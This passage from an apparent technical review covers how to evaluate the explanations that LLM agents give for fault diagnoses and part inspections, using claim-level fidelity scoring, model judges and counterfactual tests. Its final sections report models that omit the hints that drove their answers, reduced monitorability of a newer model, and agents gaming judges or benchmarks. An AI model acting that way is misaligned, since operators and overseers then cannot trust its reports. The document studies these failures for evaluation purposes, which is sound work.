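*LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design to predict defects before a part is printed. One language model extracts the settings from a 3D printer's machine code, and another extracts the recommended ranges from the manuals. Fixed code then calculates how far each setting lies outside its range and records the results in a table. If the manual gave a nozzle range of 200 to 230 °C and the machine code set 250 °C, the table would show a deviation of 20 °C, or two-thirds of the width of the range. A third model reads this table and the machine code, and predicts either one of four defects or a sound part.

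This arrangement was right about 87.5% of 200 printed parts, compared with 59.5% for the best single model. Most of its 25 errors were false alarms, so it must have flagged at least 13 of the 40 sound parts, or about a third. Eslaminia and colleagues deliberately included sound parts printed with settings outside the recommended ranges, and for those parts a correctly calculated deviation is not evidence of a defect. The code also uses the values the first two models extracted, even when they are wrong.

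### The price of tight binding

None of these designs would detect the loose clamp in the bracket example. The spectrum tool did return 4,810 Hz, so a provenance map would be complete, and a fixed evidence packet would preserve the value unchanged. The influence gate might even strengthen the error. If the labelled references came from a day when the clamp was tight, the tool would identify them correctly, and its misleading result would then be treated as corroborative.

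Measuring a bracket known to be undamaged in the same clamp, shortly before or after the suspect one, would reveal the fault. Nguyen and colleagues' host could run this check with little change if someone supplied fresh reference measurements from the same equipment.

Tying claims tightly to tool outputs can also stop an agent from naming the right cause. A language model might otherwise attribute a casting's lowered pitch to a loose clamp. But if the permitted diagnoses are "cracked" and "intact", as they would be in Agentic4PDM, it has to choose one of them. The Condition Insight Agent has a similar restriction, because its explanations must be consistent with the listed failure modes. O'Donncha and colleagues regard this as a safeguard against implausible hypotheses, and it probably is one, but it also excludes any real cause missing from the list.

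Nguyen and colleagues reply that their steps order the reasoning "without limiting what may be investigated". The judge decides what to measure, and the host controls only what the results may support. In their tests, the judge requested 31 different combinations of properties on the Paderborn data and 50 on the motor data. ZARA used 3 and 7 combinations of features, and another agent, FETA, inspected the same channels every time. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this variety doesn't prove that adapting to each case caused the better scores. The variety does show that the agent isn't following a single script. However, all the combinations come from the same register of 48 properties and lead to the same fixed set of diagnoses.

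MAKA handles unknown causes in two ways. First, the constant c in its formula captures systematic deviation that the simulation and the drift don't explain, so the software needn't assign all of it to a named cause. Second, when a check fails, the critic reports to a person what further information is needed. O'Donncha and colleagues use the "Not enough data" label for a similar purpose. These measures work when the evidence is visibly incomplete or inconsistent, but a loose clamp can produce a complete and consistent record, which would not trigger a request for help.

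LLM-ADAM suggests a partial solution for claims that no tool can test. Its first two models can add notes about unusual patterns or interactions that don't fit the fixed format. An inspection agent could have a similar field for suspected causes that its tools can't test. The software would mark these as unverified and let them trigger a human review, but not change the verdict. The agent could then write "the clamp may be loose" without presenting it as a finding. Eslaminia and colleagues don't report testing the notes separately, so it is unclear how often such a field would contain a useful suspicion rather than just give the inspector more to read.

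## Scoring explanations against the evidence

An evaluator has to score an agent's explanations even when the agent's design ties its claims to tool outputs. The evaluator first splits the text into separate claims and matches each one to a field of the evidence record. The evaluator then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the record, and combines the marks into a score.

The method comes from general fact-checking of language models. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), a study of explanations based on personal sensor data, lists several earlier versions, including FActScore, which checks small factual claims one at a time. *GSAR* (2026) adapts the idea to diagnostic agents. It stores each claim as text, with a type of evidence and references to tool outputs or earlier claims. Its judge can abstain when the input is malformed or contains too little evidence.

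### From sentences to a score

Suppose the record for a pump bearing has six fields: the label "outer-race damage", a confidence of 0.91, an envelope-spectrum peak at 87.2 Hz, a theoretical outer-race frequency of 86.9 Hz, a rising vibration trend, and a review flag that is off. An agent writes: "The bearing has outer-race damage (confidence 0.91). The envelope spectrum peaks at 87.2 Hz, close to the theoretical 86.9 Hz. Vibration has been falling. The grease is contaminated. No review is needed." This invented report contains eight claims:

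| Claim | Field | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Outer-race damage | Label | Supported |
| Confidence is 0.91 | Confidence | Supported |
| Peak at 87.2 Hz | Peak | Supported |
| Theoretical value is 86.9 Hz | Theoretical frequency | Supported |
| The two values are close | Both frequencies, after subtraction | Supported |
| Vibration is falling | Trend | Contradicted |
| The grease is contaminated | None | Absent |
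| No review is needed | Review flag | Supported |

Six of eight claims have support, so the report scores 75% by the share of claims supported and zero if a single error fails it.

The share of supported claims depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. If each sentence counted as one claim, three of five would have support, and the score for the same report would fall to 60%. The pass-or-fail result would stay the same.

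Over many reports, the two scores can lead to different conclusions. Suppose two agents each write ten reports of eight claims, and each makes ten errors. One agent makes a single error in every report. The other makes eight errors in one report, two in another and none in the rest. Both have 87.5% of their claims supported, but the pass rates are 0 out of 10 and 8 out of 10. An operator who acts on one report at a time will find the pass rate more useful. A developer who wants to know which field causes trouble needs the individual marks.

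Neither score accounts for the consequences of an error. A false statement that no review is needed could put a damaged pump back into service, whereas a misquoted confidence might change nothing. Errors can be weighted by their consequences, but somebody has to choose the weights. The share of claims supported also favours short reports, since an agent that writes only "outer-race damage" scores 100%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar flaw in another agent benchmark, where an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Scoring completeness separately, as the share of required fields that appear in the report, removes the reward for saying little.

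Numbers need a matching rule that allows for rounding and changes of unit. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, use this one for the final answers to engineering problems:

|c × ŷ − y| ≤ max(0.002 × |y|, min(c × u(ŷ), 0.01 × |y|), u(y))

Here y is the correct value, ŷ the reported one, c a unit factor such as 1,000 for kilohertz to hertz, and u one unit in the last digit shown. If the recorded peak is 87.2 Hz, a report in whole hertz may differ from it by at most 0.872 Hz. "87 Hz" and "0.087 kHz" both match, and "86 Hz" doesn't. "88 Hz" also matches, although 87.2 rounds to 87. That tolerance suits examination answers, but an inspector comparing two close fault frequencies would probably want a stricter one.

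### The tool-wear reports

Chen and colleagues failed a milling-cutter report if it contained even one error. Their evidence record holds the classifiers' outputs, the review flag, a code for the recommended action, and four values for each of the five most influential features: the attribution, its rank, the change from the first pass to the last, and the slope of a fitted line.

A script checked each report in three ways. Every number had to match its field at the precision the report used. Every statement about the wear state, the direction of a trend or the effect of a feature had to agree with the record. The report also had to give the wear state, the confidence, an interpretation of all five features and a recommended action. A report was "fully faithful" if it passed all three checks and reproduced the action code.

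The main test used 552 records, 184 from each of three random splits of the data. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote one report per record in each condition, at temperature zero and without retries:

| Evidence supplied | Prompt | Numbers match | Statements match | Complete | Fully faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | Minimal | 345 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
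| Full record | Minimal | 126 | 126 | 126 | 0 |
| Full record | Designed | 550 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| Full record | Fixed template, no language model | 552 | 552 | 552 | 552 |

When the input was only the label and confidence, the script couldn't read 203 reports because the prompt hadn't specified a format. Of the 349 readable reports, only four contained a wrong number but 228 contained invented evidence, so at least 224 reports with invented evidence passed the number check. There were only about two numbers to copy, and a model can copy those correctly while making up the rest of the report.

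With the full record and a minimal prompt, none of the 552 reports was fully faithful. This overstates the failure, because the prompt never asked for the required action code and no report contained it. Without that requirement, 126 reports (23%) would have passed. The test was also stricter than before, with about 20 numbers to check in each report. If each number had an independent 93% chance of being right, only about 23% of reports would have all 20 right. But the errors probably weren't independent. The same 126 reports passed all three checks, which suggests that most of the others failed as a whole, perhaps because of their format.

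The designed prompt raised the count to 550, and the two failures were unreadable outputs. Unlike the minimal prompt, it fixed the structure of the report, requested an action consistent with the code, and supplied ready-made descriptions, such as whether a trend was rising and whether a feature supported the label. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, so a developer who copied only the output format might not get the same result.

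The fixed template had a perfect score and took less than a hundredth of a second per report, while the language model took about ten seconds. If fidelity were the only aim, there would be no reason to use a language model here.

Chen and colleagues repeated the designed prompt with two more models, and with DeepSeek on 146 records from a second milling dataset, published by NASA:

| Model and data | Timeouts | Unreadable outputs | Reports with a content error | Fully faithful |
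|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 0 | 550 of 552 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 543 of 552 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1 | 0 | 0 | 551 of 552 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, NASA data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 146 of 146 |

The three models produced 1,645 readable reports on the main dataset, and only one contained a wrong number, so the choice among these models hardly matters for this narrow task.

The task is narrow because the model received the answers it had to reproduce. *Toward Realistic Wi-Fi Fault Diagnosis* (2026) compares evidence extracted from a model's written diagnosis with evidence that fixed rules derive from the original network data. It warns that if the model and the rules work from identical inputs, the comparison may only measure whether the model can reproduce the rules. The near-perfect scores on the milling reports are best read in the same way, as evidence of reliable copying,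 which an operator needs. They don't show that a model can interpret vibration.

To check the script, two of the researchers independently read a random sample of 100 outputs, and their judgements agreed with it every time. If the sample came only from the designed prompt, it probably contained at most one failure, so the agreement would show that the script accepts good reports without showing that it catches bad ones. Planting errors in good reports would test this directly, and these should include unexpected kinds of sentences. For example, the script might miss a remark that the coolant is low, because it is not about the wear state, a trend or a feature.

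### A perfect score for a wrong verdict

All 146 reports on the NASA data scored as fully faithful, but the classifier behind them was wrong in 25 cases, so about one report in six gave the operator the wrong wear state.

One of these was the false reject mentioned earlier, in which all the leading features supported the wrong label. The measured wear was 0.2800 mm, near the middle of the normal band of 0.2 to 0.4 mm, but the classifier returned "severe" with a confidence of 0.68.

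The attributions describe the classifier, not the tool, even though the agreement among the features may look like strong evidence. Comparing the text with this record could not have revealed the error, because nothing in the record contradicted the label.

The review flag limited the harm from wrong verdicts by making the report recommend a manual check. It was triggered by a threshold on the classifier's confidence, not by the quality of the explanation. Across the NASA data, it marked 45 cases, including 24 of the 25 errors. Those 24 included all nine cases in which a severely worn tool received a milder label. The remaining error appeared in a fully faithful report with no warning.

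### Plausible reasons for wrong commands

A human reader might notice problems that a script can't detect. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) had people rate the plausibility of language models' reasons for control commands in a laboratory production system, using a five-point scale. Each of the 100 test cases had a reference command. The task is control rather than inspection, but it also involves observed events, a decision and a stated reason.

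In one case, a conveyor failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The model instead ran the conveyor in reverse, and its stated reason was that this might clear a jam. That reason still scored 3 out of 5. A jam was possible, but the only observation in the stated reason was that the conveyor hadn't moved, which a dead motor would explain equally well.

The results for unexpected events, such as sensor failures and missing parts, show how weakly plausibility can track correctness. The published percentages imply that there were 32 of these cases. The models had no task-specific training at this stage:

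| Model | Correct commands | Mean plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 50% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69% | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 19% | 2.3 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B had the same plausibility score, although Qwen was right in about 22 cases and GPT-4o in 13. Even if the reasons for GPT-4o's correct commands all got full marks, the reasons for its 19 wrong commands must have averaged about 3.3 for its mean score to be 4.0. Xia intended a high plausibility score to reflect both a correct command and a justified reason, so wrong commands should already have lowered the score. A scale that measured only writing quality would presumably separate right commands from wrong ones even less.

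The two models with the fewest correct commands also had the lowest plausibility ratings, so these ratings can help identify a model that doesn't understand the task. They are much less useful for deciding whether to trust a single fluent explanation from a capable model.

### High marks for an agent that found no defects

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. *In-situ process monitoring for defect detection in wire-arc additive manufacturing* (Halder and Mojumder, 2026) uses this approach for agents that look for pores in 3D-printed steel. The printer melts a metal wire with an electric arc and deposits it in tracks, layer by layer. Pores inside a track can reduce its strength and fatigue life.

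The data came from a steel block of 90 tracks, printed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. X-ray tomography of the finished block found pores in 18 tracks, so the verdicts could be compared with real internal defects. The researchers used 72 tracks for training, nine for tuning and nine for testing. Only two of the test tracks were defective.

The agents had two classifiers as tools, one that read the welding current and voltage and one that read spectrograms of the sound near the torch. Each worked on two-second windows. On the test tracks, the electrical classifier had a 0.677 chance of ranking a random defective window above a random clean one, and the sound classifier had a 0.905 chance. Both had thresholds set to avoid missing defects, which caused many false alarms. Only 8.4% of the windows marked as defective by the electrical classifier were defective, and 14.1% of those marked by the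 sound classifier.

The classifiers' probabilities also stayed within narrow ranges, about 0.47 to 0.52 for electrical and 0.35 to 0.50 for sound. The agents' prompts therefore included instructions to compare windows within a track, mainly by dividing the highest probability by the lowest.

Halder and Mojumder tested four arrangements, all using GPT-4o-mini. Two had a single agent with one classifier, and a third had a single agent with both. In the fourth, two specialist agents worked separately and wrote reports for an orchestrator, which treated the sound evidence as primary and could ask for up to two repeat analyses per track. A further instance of the model reviewed the decision. Every arrangement labelled each track normal, defective or uncertain, and could flag it for a person. Each track went through 15 times, which gave 135 verdicts per arrangement:

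| Arrangement | Defects detected (recall) | Defective runs flagged | Normal runs left unflagged | Mean reasoning score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical classifier only | 0% | 100% | 41.3% | 4.04 |
| Sound classifier only | 100% | 100% | 0% | Between 3.54 and 3.74 |
| One agent, both classifiers | 100% | 100% | 50.5% | 3.54 |
| Several agents | 100% | 73.3% | 68.6% | 3.74 |

The multi-agent arrangement had the best decision accuracy (91.6%) and an F1 score of 0.821 on runs with a definite verdict. The agent that never identified a defective track had the best reasoning score.

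The judge, a separate instance of GPT-4o-mini, scored three qualities from 1 to 5, and the reasoning score is their average. Factual grounding measured report fidelity, meaning whether the text matched the tool outputs, and ranged from 3.78 to 4.41. Logical coherence ranged from 3.63 for the single agent with both classifiers to 4.04 for the multi-agent system. Modality-specific insight measured whether the text showed an understanding of each type of signal, and ranged from 2.70 for the sound agent to 3.44 for the electrical agent. The multi-agent system scored 3.37 on insight.

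The prompts help explain the electrical agent's high marks. They required every answer to discuss the classifier's false alarms and poor performance on new tracks. The judge's criteria for full marks on insight included naming such limitations, so the agent could earn credit by repeating part of its instructions. Rewarding an agent for admitting that its evidence is poor has some merit, but none of the three qualities covered whether pores could have produced the signals it cited.

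Some of the published scores are inconsistent. The electrical agent would need a coherence score of 4.27 to average 4.04, but the reported maximum is 4.04. It still seems to rank first, because even the lowest reported coherence score would give it an average of 3.83.

The problem with the flags is more serious. A score of 73.3% means that 8 of the 30 runs on defective tracks went unflagged, but Halder and Mojumder write that every defective track received a "defect" or "uncertain" verdict and that all these verdicts led to a flag. They also report identical decisions across all 15 runs of each track. If so, the accuracy could not be 91.6%, because no fraction of nine or fewer tracks equals that figure.

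The test set had only two defective tracks, so the repeated runs couldn't provide much evidence about detection. The comparison is still a useful warning about reasoning scores, and Halder and Mojumder also advise against choosing an agent by its reasoning score alone.

### How far model judges agree with engineers

A judge's scores can correlate with correct diagnoses. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) tested 12 models on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. An agent received readings from eight sensors, named a fault, and chose an action and a sensor for its next attempt if it was wrong. The best model named the right fault on its first attempt in 61.1% of runs.

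GPT-4.1, which wasn't among the models under test, rated the soundness of the agents' explanations from 0 to 100. Its average score was more than 24% higher on turns with the right diagnosis. The researchers then let three weaker models revise their first diagnosis in response to the judge, which significantly improved the first-attempt accuracy of two of them. This gain is real in the sense that the simulation, not the judge, determined which diagnoses were right. But a judge that can work out the fault itself may prefer explanations of the right fault even when the reasoning is poor, and the correlation between its scores and correct diagnoses can't rule that out alone.

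Direct comparisons with human experts have had mixed results. In *QuArch* (2025), 11 experts in computer architecture and hardware design graded 925 written answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with their consensus on 89.41% of the answers, close to the 90.92% on which the first two human graders agreed with each other. Answers were scored only as correct or incorrect, and partly correct ones counted as incorrect.

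*PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for industrial diagnosis and maintenance, found weaker agreement when Claude Sonnet 4.0 and human experts rated 30 test scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance) was 0.61 overall, 0.71 for the correctness of the reference answers and 0.55 for realism, which the model tended to overrate. These ratings concern benchmark questions, not explanations of a measured part, but a model judging explanations could plausibly also struggle to tell what is realistic on a factory floor.

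The most relevant evidence comes from Gull and colleagues, because they tested whether judges can find a faulty reason behind a correct answer. They took correct answers to engineering problems and planted a misstated rule in 60 of them. Four model judges labelled at most about a third of the planted rules as errors. The scripts that checked numbers and arithmetic flagged none, since every number was right.

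An inspection report could fail in the same way. An agent might correctly find outer-race damage and quote the right frequency, but wrongly say that outer-race impacts recur once per shaft turn. These results suggest that most model judges would accept that explanation, and a maintenance engineer who relied on it would look for the wrong frequency next time.

The same study shows where judges do help. Its scripts searched for each intermediate value expected in a correct solution, and a model judge checked only those the scripts couldn't find. The judge was given each missing value's name and correct value, so it didn't have to solve the problem. Measured against labels from three engineers per answer, the scripts alone had an F1 of 0.926, and adding the judge raised it to 0.958. But when Gull and colleagues combined their arithmetic check with a judge that looked for any kind of faulty step,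 they found only 36% of the faulty steps that engineers had marked in correct answers.

This suggests using scripts to compare numbers and a model judge to decide whether an unusual phrase refers to a known field. Deciding whether a physical rule is true still requires an engineer, or at least a reference statement of the rule that the judge can compare with the text.

Under the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, developers of any model judge should at minimum document its accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people, and design it to resist manipulation. Halder and Mojumder report no comparison of the wire-arc judge with human ratings. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured familiar styles of reasoning because it belonged to the same model family as the agents. Resistance to manipulation matters most when an agent revises its text until the judge approves, as in the espresso-machine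 study. In a factory, there would be no simulation to reveal that the agent had improved only its wording.

### A rubric for physical grounding

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* uses the term "epistemic overreach" for an explanation that makes claims its limited sensor evidence can't support. Such an explanation can use only correct fields, so a fidelity score may miss the overreach.

Developers have dealt with physical claims in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues prohibited physical causes in their reports, which removes one kind of overreach but also leaves nothing to assess for physical grounding. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* requires the language model to explain the physical link between the evidence and the diagnosis, as well as to copy every number exactly. An exact match is easy to check by script. The physical link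 needs a rubric, and the failures described so far suggest five items for it. The table applies them to the Case Western outer-race recording:

| Item | A sentence that passes | A sentence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | "Each ball strikes a pit in the fixed outer ring, so impacts recur at the ball-pass frequency." | "The impulse factor is 8.66, so the outer ring is damaged." |
| Units | "The envelope spectrum peaks at 108.4 Hz." | "The shaft vibrates at 108.4 rpm." |
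| Resolution | "The peak matches the theoretical value to within about 3 Hz." | "The 1.1 Hz difference shows that the shaft was running fast." |
| Operating condition | "The expected frequency is 107.3 Hz at 1,796 rpm for this bearing." | "The expected frequency is 107.3 Hz." |
| Contrary evidence | "The nearest multiple of shaft speed is 119.7 Hz, so rotation alone doesn't explain the peak." | "All the evidence points to outer-race damage." |

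An engineer should score the mechanism, including whether other likely conditions would produce the same evidence, because the model judges overlooked many misstated rules.

Units need a separate check because a script that matches numbers may ignore them. The scripts Gull and colleagues used to look for intermediate values compared only the numbers, not the quantity names or units. Such a script would accept "108.4 rpm" as a match for 108.4 Hz. A script could catch this error if the evidence record stored the quantity, unit and sensor with each value.

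A script can also flag any statement that depends on a difference smaller than the measurement can resolve, if the record includes the length of the recording or the uncertainty of the gauge.

The milling reports show why the operating condition belongs in the rubric. Chen and colleagues used the same report format for a small cutter turning at 10,400 rpm in stainless steel and a large one turning at 826 rpm in cast iron or steel. The format needed no changes partly because the evidence record doesn't include the cutting conditions. The threshold for "severe" wear also differed, from 0.13 mm in one dataset to 0.4 mm in the other, so the NASA tool with 0.2800 mm of wear was normal by its own dataset's limits but would have been severe by the other's. An operator can't see this difference in a report that gives only the label, even if the report is faithful.

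To score contrary evidence, the evaluator identifies the observation that would distinguish the diagnosis from its closest rival and checks whether the agent looked for it. In the simulated espresso machine, a failed heating element and a thermostat stuck off both leave the boiler cold, and the models often confused the two faults. The voltage at the element's terminals distinguishes them, because a working thermostat still supplies voltage to a failed element. An explanation that cites only the cold boiler should fail this item even if the diagnosis is correct. If no tool can measure that voltage, the explanation should name both faults.

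The evaluator should report the five marks separately, because correct units can't make up for a false mechanism. The rubric also needs testing before anyone relies on it. One practical test is to take explanations that engineers have accepted, plant one error of each kind, mix them with unaltered copies and count how many errors each rater finds. The results would also show which items a script or model judge can score and which still need an engineer.

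## Testing whether the explanation states what drove the decision

An explanation could satisfy every item in that rubric and still give a reason that did not affect the verdict, as in the borrowed-label version of the bracket example. A language model generates both the verdict and the explanation, but it need not base the verdict on the evidence it cites.

Lee and colleagues call the natural-language output of their fault-finding models "inherently explainable". An operator can read that output, but reading it can't show which piece of evidence affected the verdict. To find out, an evaluator has to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

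### Four tests on one invented bearing

In an example with invented numbers, an agent examines a bearing with eight balls, a diameter ratio of 0.2 and a contact angle of zero, on a shaft that turns 25 times per second. By the formulas given earlier, a pit in the outer race should cause 80 impacts per second and a pit in the inner race 120. The agent receives an envelope spectrum with peaks at 80 and 160 Hz, and a classifier's label, "outer-race damage". It reports outer-race damage and gives the 80 Hz peak as its reason, without mentioning the label. An evaluator collects 50 recordings on which the agent does this.

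The evaluator can then run four tests on each recording:

- Edit the cited evidence. The spectrum now shows an inner-race pattern. If the spectrum drove the verdict, the agent should report inner-race damage.
- Remove the cited evidence. Without the spectrum, an agent that relied on it should change its verdict or decline to give one.
- Add an uncited cue, such as a batch number or an earlier inspector's verdict. If the cue changes the verdict, an honest explanation should mention it.
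- Insert an error into the reasoning trace. The evaluator changes a line to "the peak matches the inner-race frequency" and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent's conclusion depends on that line, it should change.

Some verdicts change for no reason at all, so the evaluator also repeats each run with nothing altered, as Kim did. The effect of an edit is the rate of changed verdicts after the edit minus the rate on identical repeats:

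E = P(v_e ≠ v_0) − P(v_r ≠ v_0)

Here v_0 is the first verdict, v_r the verdict on the repeat and v_e the verdict after the edit. The invented results are:

| What the evaluator changes | Verdicts changed, out of 50 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical repeat) | 2 (4%) | None, by definition |
| Spectrum edited to an inner-race pattern, label kept | 5 (10%) | 6 points |
| Spectrum removed, label kept | 3 (6%) | 2 points |
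| Note added: "earlier inspector found inner-race damage" | 14 (28%) | 24 points |
| Error inserted into the reasoning trace | 6 (12%) | 8 points |
| Label changed to "inner-race damage", spectrum kept | 44 (88%) | 84 points |

The agent's stated reason has almost no influence. The difference between five changes and two could easily be chance. An evaluator who saw such small effects would run the follow-up test in the last row, which shows that the agent was following the classifier's label.

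The note from the earlier inspector also had some influence. If 3 of the 14 reports whose verdicts changed mention it, the disclosure rate is 21%. That figure is approximate, because about two of the 14 verdicts would probably have changed without the note.

It also helps to count how many verdicts changed to the expected one. An agent that switches from "outer-race damage" to "normal" after the spectrum is edited to show an inner-race pattern has reacted to the edit, but its new verdict doesn't match the evidence.

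### Why the edit belongs in the signal

The quickest way to edit the evidence is to change 80 Hz to 120 Hz in the record, but no bearing with a single inner-race pit would produce the edited record. The second peak is still at 160 Hz, which isn't a multiple of 120. A pit in the inner race would produce a second peak at 240 Hz. It would usually also produce smaller peaks at 95 and 145 Hz, because its impacts grow and fade with each turn of the shaft.

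Such a record can mislead the evaluator in both directions. A careful agent might keep its outer-race verdict because the 160 Hz peak still supports it, and the test would wrongly count the 80 Hz peak as irrelevant. Another agent might change its verdict only because the record no longer makes sense.

Changing the raw signal and rerunning the tools avoids this. The evaluator can start with a recording of a healthy bearing at the same speed and load, and add bursts of ringing at the rate of the fault:

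y(t) = x(t) + Σ a_k × h(t − k / F)

Here x is the healthy recording, h is the shape of one burst, F is the fault frequency and a_k is the strength of burst k. For an outer-race pit, F is 80 Hz and the strength stays constant. For an inner-race pit, F is 120 Hz and the strength rises and falls 25 times per second. The tools then calculate the peaks, their multiples and the overall vibration from the same altered signal, so the values stay consistent.

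Rerunning every tool creates a different problem because it also reruns the classifier. The classifier's label will probably change with the spectrum, and the verdict will change with the label, so the agent's explanation will seem faithful even if the agent relied only on the label. The evaluator therefore needs a second version in which the tools recalculate the spectrum but the classifier's original label stays. The spectrum and label can also disagree in practice, since classifiers make mistakes.

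A control should show whether the editing itself disturbs the agent. For this bearing, the evaluator could add the same bursts at irregular intervals, so the vibration would be about as strong but have no regular impact rate. If the agent still reports outer-race damage and cites a peak at 80 Hz, the peak can't be the reason.

Research on image models uses similar precautions. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits the objects and properties that a model's explanation names, then checks that each edit is valid and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which the software reconstructs the picture without removing anything. A manual audit of 141 examples from that study found that 87.9% of the edits were correct,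 which leaves about 17 faulty ones. At that error rate, even a perfectly faithful model could appear not to rely on its evidence in roughly one case in eight. Digitally erasing a blowhole from a photograph of a casting is likely to produce faulty edits too.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives another reason to rerun the system. Its editing tool changes the input and reruns the model, so the result is the model's actual decision on the changed input rather than an estimate.

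### What happens when the cited evidence disappears

No published study appears to have run these tests on an agent that inspects parts or diagnoses machine faults. Kim's plant experiment covers the first half of the cue test, which is whether the cue changes the answer. When a model was right and the specialist wrong, the model gave the specialist's wrong label 16.4 percentage points more often after seeing it than on an identical repeat. But Kim asked only for labels, so the experiment could not test whether the models' explanations would mention the specialist's influence.

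The closest industrial test uses network traffic. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label messages as "normal" or "critical". The messages were in Modbus, a protocol that control equipment uses to exchange measurements and commands. Software reduced each one to six fields, such as its direction, function code and the time since the previous message. The model's labels were about 98% accurate.

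A second call to the same model received the message and the finished label. It had to copy out the fields that supported the label, and to suggest one change that would reverse it. Since this explanation came after the verdict, it could not have caused it. Kong and colleagues then tested whether the cited fields had mattered to the original verdict:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the cited fields | 95.64% of verdicts stayed the same, with no loss of confidence |
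| Remove the cited fields | 73.15% of verdicts changed |
| Remove them, "critical" verdicts only | 95.27% changed |
| Remove them, "normal" verdicts only | 44.19% changed |
| Make the suggested change | 23.43% of verdicts changed |

The removal result is fairly good evidence that the cited fields influenced the "critical" verdicts. The keep-only result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cited fields can be enough to produce a verdict without having decided it. In the bearing example, the agent might well report outer-race damage from the spectrum alone, even though it follows the label whenever it has one.

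Removal tests will tend to be least informative about accepted parts, where a missed defect does the most harm. An agent can reject a part because of one crack, but it accepts a part because many possible signs of damage are absent, so removing any one piece of evidence may not change the verdict. For accepted parts, it makes more sense to add a defect to the signal and see whether the agent notices.

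The suggested changes were mostly wrong. An operator might read in a report that a message would have been normal with a different function code, but a rerun would confirm such a claim less than a quarter of the time, counting invalid suggestions as failures.

Kong and colleagues don't report repeated runs on identical inputs, which probably matters little because they set the model's temperature to zero. More seriously, they don't compare deleting the cited fields with deleting randomly chosen ones. There are only six fields, so deleting any two or three might change many verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes such a baseline, in which software deletes about the same amount of text at random.

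Developers can improve these results by building the tests into the system. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), on screening for money laundering, reports that counterfactual checks raised its system's score for faithfulness under evidence removal from 0.57 to 0.76 and the share of suggested changes that reversed the decision from 0.41 to 0.58.

### Sensor data that models cite but may not use

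In *TimeLitmus*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) edited real sensor data. In the traffic half of their benchmark, a model receives a history from roadside sensors and a report of an accident or similar incident, then predicts one of three levels of disruption and explains its answer. The researchers changed the sensor history so that the correct answer also changed, and gave the model each version separately.

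Eight of the ten models cited the edited factor in over 90% of the pairs. Gong and colleagues count a citation as supported by behaviour when the model gets both answers in a pair right, which these eight did in only 4.4 to 21.6% of those pairs.

This standard is stricter than asking whether the answer changed. A model that used the new history and changed its prediction, but got one of the two wrong, receives no credit. Guessing at random among three answers would get both right about 11% of the time, so some of these models were hardly better than chance at the task. People also find it hard, with three annotators averaging 46.7% on a sample of these pairs, against 30.0% for the best model. The low scores therefore reflect both poor prediction and unfaithful explanation. Counting how often the answer changed over repeated runs would help to separate the two.

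One case from the benchmark's finance half is much clearer. MiniMax-M3 received the same falling share price twice, once with news that an analyst had downgraded the company and once with news of an upgrade. Its explanations correctly described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but it predicted a strong fall both times.

### Cues that go unmentioned

Most experiments on unacknowledged influence use reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers usually ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

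Anthropic ran a study of this kind in 2025 on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models' explanations often left out what had driven their answers, and that the disclosure rate was as low as 25% for some types of hint. If an inspection agent disclosed the influence of an earlier inspector's verdict at that rate, three out of four reports influenced by the verdict would look like independent inspections.

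Later work found higher disclosure rates, but they depend heavily on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a rate of 82.6% when a combination of text-matching rules and a language model did the scoring, and 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet judge scored the same kind of output. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on sycophancy hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion. In each of the several model families tested, models disclosed hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. An earlier inspector's verdict resembles the social kind, so a factory's agent may not reach the higher figures.

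The same study found that models acknowledged hints in their thinking text but left them out of the answer, which is usually all an operator sees.

A newer model can be harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", the previous model. It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a decline in ordinary tests, which are more relevant to a factory.

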